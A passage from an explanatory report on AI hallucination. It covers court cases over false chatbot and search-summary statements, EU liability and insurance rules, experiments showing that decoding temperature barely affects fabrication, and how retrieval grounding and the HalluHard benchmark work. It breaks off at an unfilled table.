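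Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, had more success against Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. In September 2024 he found that searches for his name produced an AI answer saying he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that he sent a formal letter and complained repeatedly through Baidu's sales line and a government hotline, but Baidu never fully removed the claims. He sued to have the claims deleted and sought an eight-month apology at the top of Baidu's home page, 150,000 yuan for lost income, and compensation for distress.

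Two courts found Baidu at fault but awarded no money, because the technology was young and Baidu had eventually taken corrective steps. The remedy was an apology, which Li had received in writing by September 2026, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). The same article says he suspected that Baidu's AI was now blocking his name. If he is right, Baidu has stopped the false statement with an output filter that also withholds true answers about him, which may be a poor outcome for a lawyer who wants clients to find him.

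Google lost a similar case in Germany. In January 2026 two connected publishing companies in Munich found that its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, linked them to scams and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam" after the company name. Each summary began with "Yes", then listed typical tricks and advice for victims. The first source Google cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publishers.

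The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. By then the summaries had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

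The order is only a preliminary injunction. The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* notes that it is not a binding precedent and that a surgeon recently lost a separate German case. Google said it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

### A suspended feature and a repaid fee

In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software condensed several BBC news alerts into one notification, which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The model had the correct headlines in its prompt, so missing information can't explain the error. Because the notification carried the BBC's name, readers would blame the broadcaster. A small icon marked the text as a summary, but there was no warning that it might be wrong. The BBC complained, and other false headlines followed. In January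 2025, without any court order, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics. It brought the news summaries back later that year in iOS 26, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a report for which it had paid Deloitte's Australian firm about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations were unchanged. But clients pay for expert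 research partly so that someone checks the references, and Deloitte's review had missed these errors.

### Whether the provider is responsible for the words

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The airline never explained this argument, which the tribunal read as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

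Google's stronger argument was that German law protects search engines that merely help people find other people's pages, and usually requires them to act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. LG München I refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. The summaries had their own wording and structure, and they linked the publishers to other companies, which none of the cited pages did. Google alone controlled the algorithms, so the statements were its own. The court added that search works without AI Overviews, so liability for them does not threaten people's ability to use the internet.

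The court was also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the false statement. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious one might have no remedy. This is a strong argument for treating hallucinations differently from links, and it is strongest for extrinsic hallucinations, which have no human author. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno considers the falsehood in the case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

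The Hangzhou ruling addressed a narrower question, whether the chatbot's promise amounted to a legal declaration by the company, and held that the promise did not bind the company. The court found that an AI is not a legal person and can't act as a company's agent, that the company had not used the chatbot to communicate any such offer, and that users could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated one. A company can therefore not be bound by a promise its chatbot invents and still be liable for harm from a false statement. Moffatt, too, won on negligent misrepresentation, not because the chatbot had made a contract.

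It is unclear how far the Hangzhou reasoning would protect a shop whose own chatbot offers a refund. The shop chose to use the chatbot to tell customers about its terms, so a customer has more reason to rely on the offer than someone who asks a general assistant about a university has to rely on its answer. None of these rulings decides how a client and its developer should divide the loss, which depends mostly on their contract.

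### Whether liability requires fault

Most of these courts asked whether the company had done something wrong. The Canadian claim required a failure to take reasonable care. In Georgia, Walters failed to prove any level of fault, "not even negligence", according to Gibson Dunn, another of OpenAI's law firms. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) also presented him as a nationally known public figure. In American defamation law, public figures must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which is hard to prove when no one at the company saw the statement.

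The Hangzhou court rejected strict liability, which Chinese law applies to defective products regardless of fault, and classified the chatbot as a service. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, that its output usually isn't highly dangerous, and that its provider can't fully foresee or control what it generates. The court also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry. The points about purpose and quality standards are weaker for a narrow product. A furniture shop's chatbot has a specific purpose, and someone can check its answers against a price list.

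Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that, as a neutral technology provider, it should not be liable for them. The courts rejected this. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made fault the general basis for liability when AI causes harm, unless a statute provides otherwise. According to Sarah Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent a system is, what risks it carries, what the company did to prevent harm, and how far it could foresee and control those risks. The court's opinions guide judges but do not create new law.

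Germany is the exception among these cases, but only for injunctions. A court there can order a company to stop making an unlawful statement whether or not the company was careless, so Google's precautions could not defeat the injunction. A claim for damages would generally require fault. Good guardrails may therefore protect a developer from paying damages for past harm, but not from an order to prevent the same output in future.

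### Whether guardrails and warnings count as reasonable care

The Hangzhou court gave the most detailed answer. It set out three duties:

- **Illegal content.** The provider must screen strictly for content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty to achieve a result, so that the provider is at fault whenever such content appears.
- **Warnings.** The provider must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and must warn them at the relevant moment when important interests are at stake.
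- **Accuracy.** The provider must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry, such as retrieval. It does not have to guarantee that every answer is correct.

The third duty makes guardrails directly relevant to liability. The standard it sets also rises as the industry improves. CTILS reports that the court expected more from products for health care, counselling or emotional companionship. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises providers to keep incident logs and a record of each version of their warnings, since a company may have to prove years later what its users saw. Air Canada's case shows the risk of having no such evidence. The airline relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant text, so the case did not test whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

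OpenAI's warnings helped its defense. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist about inaccurate output. The warnings mattered partly because they were relevant to how the journalist understood the text. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the judge asked what a reasonable reader in his position would have concluded. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that the journalist admitted he had not believed the output. The same warnings might help OpenAI less if a reader believed the accusation and repeated it.

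Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German press law already applies this rule to misleading headlines, since many people read nothing else. The summaries also contained no sign that they might be unreliable, and the court thought the feature would lose much of its use if people had to check every answer. Links are also a weak safeguard in practice, since barely 1% of users clicked a source in an AI Overview in studies cited by The Next Web. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google still said after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify".

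The Munich court suggested that, as a guardrail, Google could have compared each summary with the pages it drew on, which it had not done even after the publishers complained. Developers already build filters that make this kind of comparison. The court left open whether a provider must check a statement before anyone objects to it, because the publishers had objected.

A working complaints process may therefore matter as much as any technical safeguard. Baidu and Google both lost after failing to act properly on complaints. Under the Chinese opinions that Zhao describes, a provider may be liable if it fails to respond promptly to proper notice that its service is violating someone's personality rights, such as the right to reputation. A company can be expected to deal with a false statement that a named person has reported, even though it can't foresee every false statement its product will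 make.

### What harm a claimant must show

Moffatt's loss was simply the difference between two fares, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the full price. The user in Hangzhou claimed to have missed the chance to apply to the university and spent money checking the facts, but offered no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the false information had not materially influenced the user's decision. A user who notices a hallucination before relying on it will usually have little to claim.

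This helps explain why Baidu lost and the Hangzhou company won, although both produced false statements and the same fault rule applied to both. Chinese law directly protects certain rights, including reputation, and the courts held that the invented conviction necessarily lowered Li's standing. The Hangzhou user had only a financial interest at stake. As 浙江法治报 explains, harm to such an interest does not by itself make the provider's conduct wrongful, so the court had to consider whether the company had broken a duty of care.

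Walters could not recover any damages, and the only person shown to have read the claim had not believed it. Baidu and Google, by contrast, displayed their claims to people searching for a particular name, and those people might well have been potential clients or customers. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai compares these four cases and concludes that courts are increasingly holding providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. That fits the two most recent rulings, but the provider won the other two, and four cases from three legal systems are weak evidence of a trend.

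### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is moving towards liability without fault for software, which means that a person harmed by a defect need not prove that the developer was careless. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

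The directive would still not cover most of the losses described above. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, such as an overpriced fare, or for damage to their reputation. The directive would be more likely to cover harm caused by a chatbot that invented a safe dose of a medicine.

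The claimant would still face a difficulty because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a false answer is likewise only bad information. The claimant could reply that the software itself is defective because it generates dangerous answers, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake. The claimant's argument seems to fit better with a law that expressly includes AI systems, but the courts have yet to decide. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI, so national law still largely governs other claims.

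### Whether insurance covers the loss

Some insurers, but not all, now exclude these losses. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. One version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI.

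A policy without such an exclusion may still not pay. General liability insurance usually does not cover a customer's purely financial loss, so a company in Air Canada's position would need professional liability cover or something similar. Specialist policies for AI errors also exist. Armilla, a Canadian firm, has sold one since 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If the assessment found that a chatbot gave wrong answers 5% of the time, a single invented refund rule would not show a decline. A developer who wants to claim under such a policy therefore needs to measure the product's error rate before release and keep measuring it afterwards.

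## Lowering the temperature

Developers who want fewer hallucinations often start by lowering the temperature, because it only requires changing one number in the request to the model. The common advice for factual products is to set it to zero. This removes errors caused by random sampling, but it can't help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In experiments, temperature has made little difference to how often models invent things. Many of the newest models from the large providers no longer accept the setting.

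### How temperature changes the probabilities

A model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

- pᵢ is the probability that the software picks token i.
- zᵢ is the model's score for that token, which can be negative.
- T is the temperature.
- exp is the exponential function, which makes every value positive. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1.

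A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading tokens gain probability and the others lose it. A higher temperature does the reverse. Neither changes the order of the tokens. Temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a token that is twice as probable as another at T = 1 is four times as probable at T = 0.5 and 1,024 times as probable at T = 0.1.

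The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

Suppose a shopper asks a furniture shop's chatbot how many days she has to return a table, then asks the same about a mattress. For simplicity, each possible answer is one token. For the table, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.3 and 0.1 to two wrong ones. For the mattress, it assigns 0.4 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to the right one, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two other wrong ones.

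Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and divides the result by the sum of the squares. The right answer about the table gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.78. The right answer about the mattress gets 0.09 / (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.30, the same as before.

| Temperature | Table: right answer | Mattress: right answer | Mattress: leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
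| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A low temperature prevents wrong answers about the table that come from random sampling, but it makes the model give the wrong answer about the mattress consistently. About three in ten shoppers asking about the mattress would get the right answer at T = 1, and none would at T = 0.

Lowering the temperature can also make a mistake harder to notice. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, which showed that it was guessing. At T = 0 it would probably have repeated one wrong date. Some output filters look for this kind of disagreement between answers, so they need a temperature above zero.

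### What greedy decoding gets right and wrong

There is still a good statistical argument for a low temperature. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives its three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Over many such questions, greedy decoding (T = 0) always picks the leading answer and is right 60% of the time. Sampling at T = 1 picks the correct answer with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. A calibrated model therefore gets more answers right on average at T = 0, though in this example it is still wrong 40% of the time.

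The benefit can be larger in long answers, because each token is a new chance of a bad pick. If every token carries a 1% risk of one particular bad alternative, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. At T = 0.5, the risk per token falls to about 0.01% and the chance for the whole answer to about 2%. Most bad picks only produce a clumsy word, but some start a false sentence that the model then continues.

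Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, which may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model is asked for an obscure woman's birthday. It gives a probability of 0.7 to starting with "She", which leads to "She was born on" and a date, and 0.3 to starting with "I", which leads to "I don't know". If the 365 dates are equally likely, each answer with a date has a probability of about 0.002, so "I don't know" is more than 150 times as probable as any of them. Greedy decoding still starts with "She" every time and ends with an invented date.

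In this example, lowering the temperature turns a model that abstains three times in ten into one that never abstains. If "I" had been slightly more probable than "She", the model would always have abstained. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise or lower the fabrication rate, depending on how close the model already is to abstaining.

### Top-p, random seeds and repeatable answers

Top-p also makes a model's choices less random, but by removing tokens from the draw. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the software excludes C and uses the temperature to choose between A and B. Top-p has the same weakness as temperature. In the mattress example, a top-p of 0.4 would leave only the wrong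 answer.

A random seed is the number from which the software generates its random draws. It doesn't change any probabilities. With the same seed and otherwise identical conditions, the software repeats the same draws, which helps a developer reproduce a fault but can also repeat an unlucky draw.

Determinism means that the same input always produces the same output. Many developers set the temperature to zero to get it, but the output can still vary. Computers round sums, so the order of addition matters slightly. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens have almost the same score, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The output can also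 vary when a provider changes the hardware or software that runs the model.

According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's blog, Anthropic says that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. If a client needs the same wording every time, such as for a refund policy, a stored answer that the software looks up works better. An answer that never varies can still be wrong, as in the mattress example.

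### A test of 35 models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test of the advice to use a temperature of zero. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. Roig ran each one at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, eight times for each configuration. The experiment used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them in the documents the models had to read.

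Roig's program filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents that the models could not have seen in training. Because the program had every correct answer, it could also mark the responses without human graders or another language model.

Some questions asked for a fact in a single document, and others required a model to count, add up or compare facts from several. The rest were traps about things that did not exist in the documents or details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions to which a model invented an answer.

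Roig compared the temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The table shows how many combinations did best at zero and how many at one of the three higher settings. For fabrication, the best setting is the one with the fewest invented answers.

| Measure | Best at T = 0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
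| Combining several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in most cases, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in slightly more than half of them. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

The counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they compare one setting with three. If temperature made no difference and each setting were equally likely to come first, zero would come first only about 25% of the time. On fabrication, it came first 47% of the time. The 25% is a rough benchmark, because eight runs at T = 0 mostly repeat the same answers. Luck therefore averages out less than at higher temperatures, and zero should come first or last more often by chance. The results are evidence against always using zero, but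 they don't show that a developer should raise the temperature to prevent fabrication.

The differences were also small. At the shortest document length, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. The gap was larger for a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, where it was 7.9 points. Temperature had the largest effect on questions that combined several documents, where the gap reached almost 12 points for one model.

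Fabrication rates also changed little. Roig reports each model's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting and its lowest rate at any temperature and on any hardware. At the shortest length, the two rates differed most for Llama 3.1 70B, which invented answers to 53.0% of the trap questions at its most accurate setting and 49.5% at best.

Some of these differences are probably noise. At T = 0, Qwen3 235B-A22B fabricated answers to 24.0% of the trap questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip, while DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 14.4% on AMD chips and 6.4% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects that the two systems ran different versions of the software that serves the model. If so, a software update can matter more than the temperature, and a developer should measure the error rate again after each update.

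### Endless loops

In Roig's study, temperature most clearly affected a different fault. Models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the maximum length of an answer, and Roig counted the answers that this limit cut off. With 32,000 tokens of documents, roughly 24,000 English words, most models had almost no such failures at any temperature. The failures became more common with longer documents, and they were nearly always most frequent at a temperature of zero.

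| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

According to Roig, once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating it. At a higher temperature, the software will eventually pick another token and break the loop. Eight of the ten model and length combinations with the largest effect improved with every increase in temperature.

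GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at T = 0 as at T = 1, though the rates differed by only about 2.5 percentage points. Even a low rate can matter in a busy product. With 128,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.7 failed on 0.29% of questions at T = 0. Roig calculates that a service with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day would have about 640 failures a month, compared with none at T = 1.

A loop is easier to handle than a hallucination, because the user can see that something has gone wrong and software can detect it from the length of the output. A developer could therefore keep the temperature at zero and retry at a higher temperature when an answer loops. Another option is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used, but Roig did not test it. Roig advises that a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 is often the best compromise between accuracy, fabrication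 and loops.

### Model choice and document length

Temperature seems to matter much less than the choice of model. With 32,000 tokens of documents and each model at its best setting, GLM 4.5 invented answers to 1.2% of the trap questions, while Granite 4.0 H Tiny invented answers to 78%. The median model invented answers to about a quarter of them, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%.

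Larger models did not always fabricate less. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the fabrication rate was 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion, and 27% with 405 billion. Roig argues that a model's family is a better guide than its size, and gives the GLM models as an example of a family with low fabrication throughout. But GLM 4.7 had a rate of 16% at its best setting, while the older GLM 4.6 had 7%, so a developer can't assume that the next version of a good model will be as good.

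How well a model finds facts is also a poor predictor of how often it invents them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the questions about single documents correctly, but on the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 50% of the time. A client who tests a chatbot only with questions that the documents answer would see no difference between them.

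Most models did worse on longer documents. Across the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested had fabrication rates of at least 10%. GLM 4.6's rate rose most, from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, although the model officially supports documents of that length. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B's rate rose only from 7% to 10%.

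Giving GLM 4.6 less text could prevent far more invented answers than any change in temperature. The shop's chatbot can answer a question about one mattress without having the whole catalogue in its prompt.

Roig's study covers only English, uses one testing method and includes no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were current around Christmas 2025, and newer ones may fabricate less. The study also tested only question answering, so its figures may not apply to summaries or code.

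### Other experiments

Earlier work suggested the same. In 2024 Matthew Renze gave language models multiple-choice exam questions at different temperatures and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between 0 and 1. This result is mainly of historical interest, because the models are now old and a multiple-choice question leaves little room to invent an answer.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) tested models in a situation closer to a real hallucination. They wrote short clinical cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist, and checked whether models accepted and elaborated on it. As Fan and colleagues note, setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce the hallucinations, but a prompt that warned the models about possible errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. This is what one would expect from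 the mattress example. If the most probable response to a case with an invented test is to discuss the test, greedy decoding will produce that response every time, but a warning can change which response is most probable.

Fan and colleagues also checked the effect of temperature in HalluHard, their test of longer conversations with cited sources. The table shows the share of claims that contained a hallucination or, for the coding part, the share of whole answers that did.

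| Subject | GLM-4.7, T = 0 | GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | GLM-4.7, T = 1 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Research | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medicine | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Coding | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Each model's average varies by less than half a percentage point across temperatures, and the changes within subjects follow no pattern. The gap between the two models is about 17 points. The test is useful because it includes a leading closed model and requires long answers, neither of which Roig covered, but it is limited to two models and to questions chosen to be hard.

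These experiments measure different things, so their numbers can't be combined. In all of them, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 was a weak guardrail against hallucination. They provide less evidence on temperatures above 1, which neither Roig nor Fan and colleagues tested. Very high temperatures make improbable tokens more likely, so developers have no reason to expect more accurate output from these settings.

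### Which models still accept a temperature

Developers who run an open-weight model on their own servers can set any temperature they like. Those who rent a model increasingly can't.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping the temperature at its default of 1, warning that lower values could make the models loop or perform worse, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. The warning about loops fits Roig's results, although Roig tested no Gemini models. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* then told developers to remove the temperature setting from all requests to Gemini 3 models. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and future generations of its models will return an error if a request includes it.

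The ignored setting is the riskier of the two for developers, because they get no warning that it has stopped working. Google redirects requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a product built on the older model with a temperature of zero may now run at the default temperature, even though its code hasn't changed.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, returned an error for any temperature other than the default. The same rule applies to Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists temperature among the settings that return an error, and the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave it out. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept a temperature setting.

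**OpenAI.** According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, only the default temperature of 1 is supported. OpenAI does accept a temperature setting for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when the developer switches reasoning off, but the request fails with reasoning on. Fan and colleagues' description of the temperature as fixed for the GPT family is therefore slightly too broad.

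Google's stated reason is that it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default setting. This is plausible, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and a loop anywhere in them can ruin the result. However, one participant in the OpenAI thread objected that being a reasoning model is not a valid reason to have no temperature setting.

The change also affects guardrails that use a language model as a checker. NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's guardrail toolkit, set the temperature to 0.001 when it used a model to check an input or an answer, but OpenAI's reasoning models rejected requests with that setting. Pouyanpi (2025), in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*, proposed leaving the temperature out for these models, and the toolkit adopted the change in January 2026. For these models, the check now runs at the default of 1, so it may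 pass a borderline answer once and block it the next time. A developer can reduce this variation by running the check several times and taking the majority verdict, but this costs several times as much.

Instead of a low temperature, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules, and Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt. Text in the prompt leaves the draw as random as before but changes the scores, so it can make the right answer the most likely one, which no temperature can do. If the shop's chatbot has the mattress policy in its prompt, the probability of the right number of days may rise from 0.3 to nearly 1, and the temperature then hardly matters.

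## Grounding answers in documents

Grounding means basing an answer on documents supplied to the model, so that each claim has a source. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues named in 2020. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This gives the model facts it never learned, and in tests it prevents many hallucinations. In many of those that remain, the model cites a real document that does not support the claim.

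### A refund question, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop lets customers return unused furniture within 30 days and mattresses, even used ones, within 100 nights. A shopper tells the shop's chatbot about her new mattress, then asks, "Can I still return it after six weeks?"

Long before a customer asks a question, software splits the shop's documents into passages, often a few hundred words each, because a prompt containing the whole catalogue would cost more and most models do worse with long documents. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and these lists form the index. A split in the wrong place can separate a passage from the context it needs. If one passage ends with the heading "Mattresses" and the next begins "Customers have 100 nights to decide", nothing in the second passage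 shows which product it covers. Developers reduce this risk by repeating the heading in every passage or letting neighbouring passages overlap.

When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into numbers too, and the software compares it with the passages. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lists' lengths as vectors means that only their direction affects the result. The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the texts should be in meaning.

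The shopper wrote "it", not "mattress", so the general furniture rule might score 0.81 and the mattress rule only 0.76. If other passages about returns score in between and the software keeps only the top three, the mattress rule never reaches the model. The chatbot then accurately reports the wrong rule and tells her that her 30 days are over. To avoid this, many products have a model rewrite the question before searching, for example as "Can I return a mattress after six weeks?"

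Specialised vocabulary also makes retrieval harder. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) considered a retrieval index impractical for the ambiguous abbreviations of the heating and cooling trade. They put structured equipment data in the prompt instead, and a judge rated the result better than the plain answer in all 100 trials. However, the judge was the same model that wrote the answers, and every trial used the same task. The approach still makes sense for a small collection. A shop with a two-page returns policy can include all of it in every prompt and avoid searching.

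Sometimes no document contains the answer. Suppose the shopper asks what the shop charges to collect a mattress, and no document mentions a fee. The software still returns its top three passages, because it ranks them by similarity and doesn't check whether any of them answers the question. A minimum similarity score would screen out questions about the weather but not this one, because a passage about mattress returns closely resembles the question whether or not it gives a price. The model then receives passages that look relevant and may make up an answer such as "free collection".

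The product then puts the passages in the prompt, each with a number or title, and adds an instruction. A typical instruction is to answer only from these passages, cite one for every claim, and say so if they don't contain the answer. This makes a grounded answer more likely, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training. If most shops in the training text allow 30 days, the model may answer "30 days" even when the 100-night rule is in its prompt. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of this fault partly measure how well a model follows instructions, since the model has to restrict itself to the supplied text.

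The model writes citations one token at a time, like the rest of the answer, so a citation is not a record of where a claim came from. The chatbot might write that the shopper has 100 nights and that collection is free, then cite the mattress rule for both. The link works and the passage confirms the 100 nights, so she has little reason to doubt the free collection, which the passage doesn't support. Software can easily check that a cited passage exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it, which some output filters attempt.

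### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, measures how often models make unsupported claims in long answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial legal research tools. The research questions draw on scientific papers, half of which have 5 to 30 citations and half more than 1,000. The medical questions draw on published clinical guidelines.

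A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes two natural follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

The judge is also built from language models. For law, research and medicine, it works in four stages:

1. It extracts individual claims from the answer, each with its reference.
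2. It searches the web for evidence, with up to five rounds of five results, and stops early if it has found enough.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant text, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference exists and whether it supports the claim, which has to pass both checks.

An older method, SAFE, uses only the snippets that a search engine displays, so it can miss evidence deep in a document. Having the full text matters most for claims about a table or a footnote.

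Code rarely comes with citations, so for coding the judge reads the whole answer. It marks the answer as a hallucination if the code installs or imports a package that doesn't exist, or uses a function or option that doesn't exist.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked five claims per answer, giving up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. They used all 200 coding questions. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

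| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
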